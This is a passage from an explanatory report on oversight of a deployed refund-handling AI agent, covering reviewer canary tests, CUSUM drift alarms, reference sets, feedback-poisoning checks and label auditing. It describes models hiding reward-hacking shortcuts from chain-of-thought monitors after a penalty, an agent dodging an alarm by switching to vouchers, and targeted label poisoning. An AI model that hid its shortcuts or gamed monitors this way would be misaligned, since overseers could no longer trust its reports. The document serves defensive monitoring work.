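Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and the study didn't test whether the games predicted good work. It didn't follow the models through successive rounds of hiring and retraining, so it can't show whether the bias grew. The evidence for hardening still comes from mathematics, simulations such as the Oakland urn, and laboratory work such as the hiring game. None of these studies followed a deployed agent through repeated updates and measured a group bias growing because of the agent's own decisions.

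### When feedback reduces bias

The same mechanisms can also reduce error. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and saw an algorithm's answer after each estimate. When the algorithm was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They could not have improved by copying, because they made each estimate before seeing the answer. Accurate labels also kept the face-judging model's bias from growing.

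Both cases depend on a source of correct answers that the biased party doesn't control. At the refund company, that could be the courier's investigation of claims paid at random, or reviewers who judge a sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendation.

Independent reviewers don't have to be perfect. In the example above, they would mark 13.2% of the district's claims as fraudulent, which looks even worse than the agent's mistaken 12%. But most of those are honest claims that the reviewers wrongly rejected. If the company knows that they catch a share $h$ of frauds and wrongly reject a share $f$ of honest claims, it can recover the true rate:

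$$\frac{\text{share rejected} - f}{h - f} = \frac{0.132 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.04$$

With 1,000 claims, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 4% from 12%. For the influenced reviewer, $h - f$ is only 0.16 and the standard error is about 7.5 points, too large to distinguish the two rates. The calculation also fails if the company uses the wrong values of $h$ and $f$, which can happen because reviewers who are accurate on most claims may be much less accurate on claims from one district.

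## Testing whether reviewers are still reviewing

The refund company can correct for its reviewers' mistakes only if it knows how often they make them. Approval records don't show this, because nobody knows how many of the proposals were bad. The company can instead measure it with seeded test cases, which are cases with known right answers placed among the real ones. If it plants 50 bad refunds and its reviewers reject 40, their estimated catch rate is 80%, regardless of how good the agent's own proposals are.

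Mitchell and colleagues list such tests, which they call canaries, among ways to monitor human oversight. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a canary could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. A single miss is weak grounds for any of these, since even a reviewer who catches 90% of bad refunds misses one in ten.

### Planting a bad refund

The best errors to plant are ones the agent has actually made. When Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a hospital's screening work, they included some that earlier readers had missed but that a radiologist could see in hindsight. The refund company could reuse bad refunds discovered after approval, with the names and dates changed.

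Each test case needs an answer that experts accept, because a reviewer who "misses" a borderline case may just be more tolerant of risk. Of the 125 actions that Turan gave to simulated reviewers, one reviewer called 87 safe and another called only 45 safe.

The mix of faults matters too. If fault type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the agent's real errors and reviewers catch a share $h_i$ of that type, the overall catch rate is

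$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of refunds for the wrong amount but only 30% of refunds for parcels that actually arrived. A test with equal numbers of each error would show a 60% catch rate. If nine in ten real errors involve parcels that arrived, reviewers catch only 36% of real errors.

The company should also plant some good refunds, as Evans and colleagues did with 50 healthy cases. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

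Software then places the tests at random. If each proposal has an independent 1% chance of being followed by a test, seeing one test doesn't help a reviewer predict when the next will come. Tests also appear throughout the working day, so the company can compare fresh reviewers with tired ones.

A verdict on a planted case must not have real effects. Evans and colleagues gave their cases invented names and identity numbers, and blocked them from official reporting. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported noticing one before that. If the software shows a planted proposal in place of a real one, the reviewer still has to judge the real one afterwards.

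Scoring should account for the reason behind each rejection. A reviewer who rejects a planted refund because the customer's name looks invented has spotted the test but may have missed the fault.

The company has to keep verdicts on planted refunds out of training and the agent's memory. If a reviewer approves a planted refund and the database stores the usual 1 for an approval, the next update rewards the agent for a bad refund that the company wrote. Correct rejections have to be left out too, because the policy-gradient update assumes that the agent chose the action.

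### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 3 of 20 planted cases. Their estimated catch rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3%, they would be very unlikely to catch three or more, and if it were 38%, they would be very unlikely to catch three or fewer. Twenty cases are therefore enough to show that this reviewer isn't careful, but not to tell whether they catch almost nothing or one in three. Anthropic's 13.6% estimate, from 1,053 tests, has a margin of error of about 2 points.

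For larger samples, the number of tests needed for a margin of $m$ either way is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3.84\,h(1-h)}{m^2}$$

When $h$ is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 points takes 96 tests. A reviewer who handles 200 proposals a day and gets a test after 1% of them would need 48 working days, and their habits may change in that time. Ten such reviewers together would reach 96 tests in five days, so most teams will have to pool their reviewers' results to get an estimate quickly.

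A team average hides differences between reviewers. An average of 80% could come from ten reviewers who each catch 80%, or from eight who catch everything and two who catch nothing. Tests can quickly expose a reviewer who catches nothing, since one who catches 80% would miss five out of five only about once in 3,000 sets. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 images and caught 84% of cancers on average, with individual results from 63% to 97%. Each saw only about 30 cancers, so chance could explain much of that spread. Their false-alarm rates on about 170 healthy cases each ranged from 15% to 66%, far too widely for chance to explain.

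A running score called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can flag a decline without waiting for a large sample. The company adds 2 to a reviewer's score for each missed test and subtracts 1 for each catch, but the score never goes below zero. It investigates when the score reaches 10. These weights suit a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%, which makes a miss 2.5 times as likely as before and a catch 0.625 times as likely. The natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.92 and −0.47, or roughly 2 to −1.

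| True catch rate | Average number of tests before the alarm | Working days at two tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no decline) | 658 | 329 |
| 70% | 89 | 45 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 |
| 13.6% | 6 | 3 |

The averages assume that the score starts at zero. The method detects a collapse within days but takes about nine weeks to detect a slide to 70%. Ten reviewers whose behavior hasn't changed will together set off a false alarm about every 33 working days, so an alarm is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, not a finding against them.

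### False threats in airport scans

Airports have planted test cases for decades. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use it to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

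*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines put a false threat into 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button and learned at once whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener examined the same bag again without it.

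Screeners' scores on false images predicted their performance with real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of the items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener whose score was one standard deviation above average. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real objects, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would find 90% of real threats.

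It is less clear how much the tests improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system. In its own experiments, students searched for rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers planted extra targets, detection of the real ones rose, but mainly for the letter they planted most often. In one experiment, students found that letter 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. For the letter that made up a fifth of the planted targets, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter the researchers never planted.

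A quarter of the displays in those two experiments were tests, far more than a company could add to a reviewer's queue. Adding fewer tests may do little to improve detection. The cases that Evans and colleagues planted raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers. When half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers. A few tests a day may measure the attention of the refund company's reviewers well but do little to restore it. If the company plants only refunds for the wrong amount, reviewers may get better at checking amounts but not at checking whether the parcel arrived.

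### Tests that look like tests

Reviewers can sometimes spot a planted fault because it looks artificial. In airport scans, for example, a false bomb sometimes lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images with and without the false threat. About one image in six had this flaw, which made the threat easier to find, but removing the flaw would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

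The choice of bag mattered much more. When the researchers left out simple, uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, planting bad refunds in short, simple complaints would make reviewers look better than they are.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise repeated tests. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but it isn't possible to tell from the data whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%.

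Reviewers can learn to recognise the people who test them, as well as the tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests that local staff had been running at American airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports. Officials already suspected that local tests weren't staying secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers its screeners wouldn't know. The gap later narrowed as headquarters followed up the results with local managers. The refund company could run a similar check by having an outsider write some of its test cases. If reviewers catch 90% of the usual cases and 60% of the outsider's, either they have learned the usual style or the outsider's cases are harder.

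Someone also has to check that the tests are running. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports sent headquarters no results from false threat images, partly because older machines couldn't upload them automatically.

Employees may reasonably object to being tested in secret. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a stake in it. If missing a test lowers a reviewer's pay, the safe response is to reject every doubtful refund, which denies refunds to honest customers.

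Secrecy about the whole programme isn't necessary. Airport screeners know that the machines test them, and the radiologists gave written consent. What has to stay secret is which cases are tests. The stronger objection concerns penalties based on too little data. Psychologists measure the reliability of a score by the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences. If a test has reliability $r_1$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

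$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Averaged over the four years, a screener's score needed 125 false images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and that took 214 images. In the last half-year, when most scores were high and close together, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. At two tests per working day, a refund reviewer would need more than five months to reach 214. Approvers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, which would reduce the number of tests needed, but until a company has measured this, it has good reason to use individual results to offer breaks and training rather than to set pay.

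### What review time and disagreement can reveal

Tests can only be run occasionally, but the software records data on every ordinary review. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and how often they ask for more evidence, though all three can change for innocent reasons.

Reviewers may have stopped checking proposals carefully if review times get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated proposals take no longer than simple ones. But reviews can also get faster because a reviewer who has handled 5,000 late parcels knows which line of the tracking record to read, or because the agent has started putting that line at the top.

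Detection can also change without a matching change in review time. In the letter-search experiment that tracked eye movements, planting extra targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but people spent no longer on displays without a target. Wen and colleagues' reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and caught fewer of its errors. Review time is most convincing when it is extremely short. For example, a reviewer who approves after two seconds hasn't read a tracking record that takes ten seconds to load.

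Like a rising approval rate, falling disagreement can mean either that the reviewer has given up or that the agent has improved. Comparing rejections at different hours of the same day helps separate the two. If the software assigns proposals in random order and nobody updates the agent during the day, a better agent can't explain why the same reviewer rejects fewer proposals at four o'clock than at nine. The reviewer could still have learned something during the day, but a drop that recurs every afternoon and disappears by the next morning looks like fatigue.

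Mitchell and colleagues added requests for evidence to the inventory themselves, and they report no test of this measure. They reason that a reviewer who stops asking questions, especially when the stakes rise, has probably stopped reviewing. But the reviewer may have less to ask because the agent now attaches the evidence. The company could find out by planting a few proposals with the tracking record removed, which nobody could responsibly approve without asking for the record. Used alone, a count of opened records is easy to inflate, since a reviewer can open them without reading them.

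These signs are most useful for deciding when to test more. If review times suddenly halve, the company can double the number of planted cases that week. It should analyse those extra tests separately, because including them in the average would give too much weight to periods when the company already suspected a problem.

### A second opinion on real cases

In a blind second review, another person judges a random sample of the agent's proposals without seeing the original verdicts. The proposals are real, so nobody has to invent a fault. The sample should include rejected proposals as well as approved ones, or the second reviewer will know what the first one decided.

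Medicine offers a precedent. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* summarises studies in which blinded reviewers re-examined the last scan before a cancer diagnosis, which the original reader had judged normal, and could find 20–30% of the cancers. Evans and colleagues note that such estimates range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that a cancer appeared later. A refund reviewer who knows that a customer turned out to be a fraudster will also find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time.

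Simply counting how often two reviewers agree can be misleading. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 cases in which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but because each passes 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

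Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. Low agreement doesn't prove carelessness either. Turan's simulated reviewers had different attitudes to risk, and their kappa, in a version for three or more reviewers, was only 0.52.

A company can also estimate the catch rate from second reviews. Suppose two people independently review the same 5,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad, and a third person correctly settles every rejection. The regular reviewer catches 7 bad proposals and the second reviewer catches 45, including 6 of those 7. The regular reviewer therefore caught 6 of the second reviewer's 45, or 13%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 27%. Planting 45 bad refunds would have taken far less work than reviewing 5,000 proposals twice. Jarmak makes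 the related point that if 100 ordinary cases contain only two defects, missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 points.

The estimate also assumes that the two reviewers don't overlook the same things. Suppose half of the bad proposals are obvious and the other half look perfect, and both reviewers catch only the obvious ones, without missing any. The calculation then gives a catch rate of 100%, although the true rate is 50%. With planted cases, the company knows about every planted fault, including the ones that nobody catches.

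## Detecting drift in the agent and corruption in its feedback

Planted cases measure the reviewers. To find out whether the agent has changed, the refund company has to compare it with something its feedback hasn't influenced, such as an earlier version or a set of independently judged cases.

### Two versions on the same cases

A reference set is a fixed set of independently judged cases that the company keeps out of training and uses to compare versions of the agent. Suppose the refund company picks 400 past complaints, and experts decide each one from the full tracking record without seeing what any agent proposed. The company then runs the current version and each new one on all 400.

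Jarmak recommends comparing the results item by item. Suppose both versions are right on 340 complaints and wrong on 30. The old version alone is right on 22, and the new one alone is right on 8. Accuracy has fallen from 90.5% to 87%. If the company treated the two scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the change would run from −7.9 to +0.9 points, which doesn't rule out an improvement. But both versions faced the same complaints, so only the 30 on which they differ affect the comparison. With $n_-$ cases that got worse, $n_+$ that got better and $n$ in total, the standard error of the change is

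$$\frac{\sqrt{n_- + n_+ - (n_- - n_+)^2/n}}{n}$$

or about 1.4 points here. The interval shrinks to between −6.2 and −0.8, so the new version is probably worse. A model can also answer the same complaint differently on two runs, and the company should run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance.

A random sample may contain too few dangerous cases. In Jarmak's example, only 2% of ordinary cases have defects, while 95% are routine and 3% borderline. Taking 40 of each kind gives a usable result for all three, and the company can weight them back to get the overall accuracy:

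$$0.95\,a_{\text{routine}} + 0.03\,a_{\text{borderline}} + 0.02\,a_{\text{defect}}$$

If accuracy on defects fell from 90% to 50%, this overall figure would drop by only 0.8 points, so the company should also report the three results separately.

The company should also keep an early version for comparison. If each of 20 updates lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, comparing each version with the previous one probably won't reveal the decline, but the total loss is 6 points. A saved version has to include the agent's memory, tools and standing rules as well as its weights. Running the new version with and without its memory helps show where a change came from. The test copy shouldn't be able to write to the live memory, or the agent could later look up the reference cases.

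### Approval and audited quality

A reference set contains old complaints, so the company also needs to audit current work through blind second reviews of a random sample. If a share $\beta$ of proposals is bad, the gap between the approval rate and the share that is really good is

$$\beta(1-h) - (1-\beta)f$$

where $h$ is the reviewers' catch rate and $f$ their false-rejection rate. It is the share of proposals they wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject.

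| Situation | Bad proposals | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate | Audited quality | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3% | 13.6% | 3% | 96.7% | 97% | −0.3 |
| The agent gets worse | 9% | 13.6% | 3% | 96.0% | 91% | 5.0 |
| The reviewers tire as well | 9% | 5% | 1% | 98.6% | 91% | 7.6 |

In the bottom row, approval is higher than at the start, although the agent makes three times as many bad proposals. Jarmak describes the same pattern, in which a proxy score keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked, and recommends watching how the two move relative to each other. Auditing 300 proposals at the start and 300 later would measure the six-point fall in quality to within about 3.8 points.

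A widening gap doesn't show whether the agent or the reviewers changed, but seeded test cases can. The audit should also include some complaints for which the agent proposed nothing, since wrongly withheld refunds never reach a reviewer.

### Counting particular behaviours

Some behaviours are easy to count without judging whether each instance was right. The refund company's software can log how often the agent proposes refunds, refuses requests or consults a specialist. A coding company can log edits and questions, and this kind of monitoring revealed Composer's falling edit rate.

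Detecting other behaviours requires reading the text, which a second model can do in bulk. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran automatic raters over Gemini models' reasoning and replies to 50,000 random, anonymised user prompts, with a separate rater for each behaviour. Most of the safety-relevant properties the team examined seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The team cautioned that many of the raters' positive results were probably false positives.

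False positives can hide most of a change. Suppose a rater catches 80% of real instances of a behaviour and wrongly flags 2% of other replies. If the behaviour doubles from 1% to 2% of replies, the share flagged rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. With 50,000 replies, that increase is far too large to be chance, but it would be the same if the behaviour stayed at 1% and a new writing style raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.8%. To tell these cases apart, people have to check a sample of the flagged replies from each version.

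### A CUSUM alarm for the refund rate

Suppose the agent handles 400 complaints a week and normally proposes refunds on 20% of them. Chance gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the company waited for a weekly rate above 26%, three standard deviations over the usual rate, it would take roughly 40 weeks on average to notice a lasting rise to 22%.

A CUSUM, like the one for reviewers' missed tests, can add up small weekly rises in the refund rate:

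$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - x_0 - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's rate, $x_0$ is the usual rate and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score $S$ starts at zero, and the company investigates when $S$ passes a limit $L$. Engineers usually set $k$ to half the change they want to detect. To detect a rise of 2 points, the company sets $k$ to 1, so $S$ rises each week by the amount the rate exceeds 21%.

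With a limit of 8, six weeks might go as follows.

| Week | Refund rate | Rate minus 21 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 22.0% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 23.5% | 2.5 | 8.5 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would look alarming alone. The limit determines how the company trades speed against false alarms, as these approximate averages show.

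| Limit | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect 21% | Weeks to detect 22% | Weeks to detect 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 118 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 336 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 930 | 38 | 10 | 4 |

Raising the limit from 6 to 10 makes false alarms about eight times rarer and delays detection of a 2-point rise by four weeks. At a limit of 8, a single score sets off one false alarm in 336 weeks. A company that tracks 20 behaviours and watches for both rises and falls has 40 scores. If they varied independently, one of them would set off a false alarm about every eight weeks at a limit of 8, or every 23 weeks at a limit of 10.

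The usual rate has to come from a period when audits showed that the agent was working well. If the company instead recalculates it from the previous four weeks, a slow drift raises the usual rate too. A rate that climbs by 0.25 points each week is only about 0.6 points above its average for the previous four weeks, which is less than the 1-point allowance. The score therefore tends to fall back to zero, even though the rate would rise from 20% to 33% in a year.

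### Has the agent changed, or have the complaints?

A rise in refunds may be the right response to a courier strike. Suppose lost parcels usually make up 20% of complaints, and the agent proposes refunds on 60% of them and on 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 20%. If lost parcels become 30% of complaints during a strike, the overall rate rises to 25%, although the agent treats each kind of complaint as before.

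The overall rate would also reach 25% if the mix stayed the same and the agent began proposing refunds on 16.25% of the other complaints. To tell the two apart, the company can calculate what the rate would have been with the old mix:

$$x_t^{\text{fixed}} = \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}$$

where $w_i$ is the usual share of complaints of type $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is this week's refund rate for that type. This gives 20% in the strike and 25% in the case of drift, so the fixed-mix rate is a better input for the CUSUM.

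The calculation fails if complaints change in ways that the categories don't record, such as parcels being lost for longer. The company can then run a saved version of the agent on this week's complaints and log its proposals without sending them to anyone. The complaints have changed if the saved version also proposes refunds on 25% of them, but if it stays at 20%, the agent has changed.

The agent may even cause the complaints to change. Once customers learn that weak claims succeed, more of them may file them, and the saved version might propose refunds on many of those too. Only an audit would show that fewer customers were owed the money.

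### Checking who supplied the feedback

If the agent has changed, its feedback may be the reason. To check, the company needs to record the account that gave each verdict, the time, the version of the agent, and what the reviewer could see. Three checks use these records, and each needs to be run on one kind of case at a time, because an attacker can target a small group of cases without affecting the totals.

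The company can start by measuring how much of the feedback comes from a few accounts. If account $i$ gives a share $s_i$ of the verdicts, the effective number of accounts is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If 30 reviewers each give five of the 150 verdicts on one courier's parcels, this measure equals 30. If one account gives 100 of the verdicts and fifty others give one each, it falls to 2.2, even though more people took part. The busy account may belong to the specialist for that courier, so a low number is a reason to audit those verdicts, not proof of an attack.

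An attacker could instead spread the ratings over 100 accounts, but might send them in a burst. Suppose a certain kind of reply normally receives two thumbs-down clicks an hour. If clicks arrive independently, the chance of 12 or more in one hour is about 1.4 in a million. A company that checks 500 kinds of reply every hour makes 4.4 million checks a year, so it would see about six such bursts a year by chance. It would probably see many more in practice, because an outage or a new release can annoy many people at once. A patient attacker who adds one false rating a day to the usual 48 would escape this check.

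The third check compares each account's verdicts with trusted labels. If an honest reviewer disagrees with the experts on 10% of cases, the chance of disagreeing on six or more out of ten is about one in 6,800, so this check exposes someone who gives false verdicts everywhere. But if one courier's parcels make up 1.5% of all cases and a reviewer lies only about two-thirds of those parcels, a random set of 200 trusted cases would contain about two of the lies, along with about 20 honest mistakes. The trusted cases therefore have to come from the part of the work that the attacker is targeting. Even then, this check can't find poison like Jian and Yang's altered images, whose labels were all correct.

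### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

If the company knows which behaviour has changed, it can work backwards to the feedback responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's performance would change if one training example had slightly more weight. In Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, the influence of example $i$ on a small trusted set is

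$$I_i = -\,g_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on that example, and $g_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. If the two gradients point in opposite directions after this correction, $I_i$ is positive, and learning from the example makes the model worse on the trusted cases.

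Min and colleagues trained a reward model on 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies, after reversing some of the labels to imitate biased raters. They reversed 984 labels to favour longer replies in one test and about 625 to favour sycophantic replies in another. They then ranked the examples by influence. A reversed label ranked above a randomly chosen unreversed label 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other ranking methods and 50% for chance.

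They also applied the method to the original data, without reversing any labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random hundred. That makes the method useful for choosing what to audit, but unsafe as an automatic filter, because 38 of the 100 labels were correct and 15 were ties. The problem is worse when false labels are rare. If 100 of the refund company's 10,000 verdicts were false, a ranking with 80% accuracy of this kind might flag 64 of them along with 1,980 true ones.

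The trusted set can be small, since 50 examples were enough, but it has to match the suspected fault. When Min and colleagues used trusted examples from a different dataset, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. So if the refund company suspects false approvals for parcels that arrived, its trusted set should consist of complaints about such parcels. It could then check which accounts gave the 100 most suspicious verdicts. A cluster from three accounts would be a much stronger lead than the influence scores alone.

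*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) discusses how researchers specify the behaviour they want to trace. One of its tests includes poisoned examples with a trigger and harmless examples with the same trigger in another context. A method that only finds examples with the trigger would flag both as poisoned.

Tracing is less reliable for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Nautiyal (2026) tested several tracing methods on a planted behaviour in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. A small Qwen model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then from a bonus reward on some of its early attempts. The rewarded attempts were a real cause of the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing them and retraining had lowered the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random attempts had no effect.

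The best method aimed at the behaviour identified the responsible attempts with a precision of 39% to 42%, compared with about 9% by chance. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, achieved the same precision. This kind of training depends on differences in reward within groups of answers, and the bonus had created those differences, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything at all.

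Nautiyal then tried to tell individual attempts apart. The main method succeeded in two of three otherwise identical training runs, but it performed close to chance when it scored a new batch of answers from one of those two models. A company that relied on a single run to trace its agent's refunds to particular approvals could easily blame the wrong reviewer.

Some drift can't be traced to a small set of examples. A speed bonus, for instance, acts through thousands of records that are each accurate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper is only days old, but measuring those pressures may be more useful than looking for individual examples when the suspected cause is an incentive rather than a false label.

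### Looking inside the reward model

Another way to find bad labels is to examine what a reward model has learned from them. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of replies, most of them chosen to teach safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as content that promotes discrimination.

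Of 16,384 features, the researchers kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected replies and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They scored each pair of replies as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(\text{preferred})}{\text{length of preferred}} - \frac{\Phi(\text{rejected})}{\text{length of rejected}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones. A high score means that the label strongly favours the safer reply. A low or negative score means that the label may be wrong.

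To test whether these scores identified the labels that mattered, Shi and colleagues reversed the highest-scoring 0.5% to 5% and trained new reward models. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model on a standard benchmark.

| Labels reversed | Safety, highest-scoring pairs | Chat, highest-scoring pairs | Safety, random pairs | Chat, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
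| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 89.1 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by nine points, while reversing ten times as many at random had no clear effect on it. A 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The ranking would be as useful to an attacker who could change labels as to a company checking them.

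In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring pairs, which were the most likely to have bad labels. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Removing more helped less, probably because it also discarded unusual but correct examples. These gains are modest, since even random reversals moved the safety score by almost a point. The improved scores are also only indirect evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

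The method depends on a reward model that has already learned a rough concept of safety. If most of its training labels were false, the method might use the model's features to rank the correct labels as suspicious.

### Why general scores can stay level

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the attack lowered the model's safety score by 20 points, but its chat score was slightly higher afterwards. Hillel and colleagues likewise found general knowledge unchanged after poisoning. A general benchmark averages many abilities, so a fault in one of them may barely affect the result. If a behaviour matters in 1% of the questions and accuracy on those falls from 90% to 30%, the total score drops by only 0.6 points. That is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points on a 1,000-question test with a score near 80%.

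User satisfaction can rise even as an agent drifts from its objective. Suppose 5% of the refund company's customers get money they aren't owed and give the agent five stars instead of two. The average rating goes up by 0.15 stars, and the people who pay for those refunds don't fill in the survey. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed its tests partly because they measured how much users liked it.

Tracking specific behaviours solves this only for the behaviours someone thought to track. The company still needs people to read a random sample of the agent's work without a checklist, and to take it seriously when something seems off, even if they can't say what.

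### When Google's monitor became part of the reward

Training can also act on a measure and stop it from working. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

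Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

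This could mislead a monitor. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 in its reasoning. By the end it took 126 and mentioned 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report that shortcuts had fallen by 10%.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training can favour the second option because the model keeps the reward the shortcut earns. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. More generally, if a company trains on any signal it uses to detect a fault, the signal may improve while the fault remains.

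At the refund company, a manager might respond to the CUSUM alarm by penalising the agent whenever its refund rate exceeds 22%. The agent could then offer vouchers instead, and the alarm would not go off. The company should fix the cause, such as a speed bonus, and keep the refund rate as a measure.

Repeated testing can have a similar effect without any penalty. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing the reference-set test, and the company keeps retraining until one passes, there is an 88% chance that one of the first 20 bad versions passes. A second reference set, used only for the final decision, reduces this risk.

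Keeping written reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together the findings suggest that written reasoning will become a weaker monitoring signal as models improve.

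Training on reasoning isn't always harmful, though. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Their method uses no monitor and no labels, so the model isn't rewarded for looking innocent. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. A company using this method would still need a separate check on what the agent did.

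### Matching faults to measures

The delays below come from the refund examples where they are given in weeks or days, and would differ with the number of cases.

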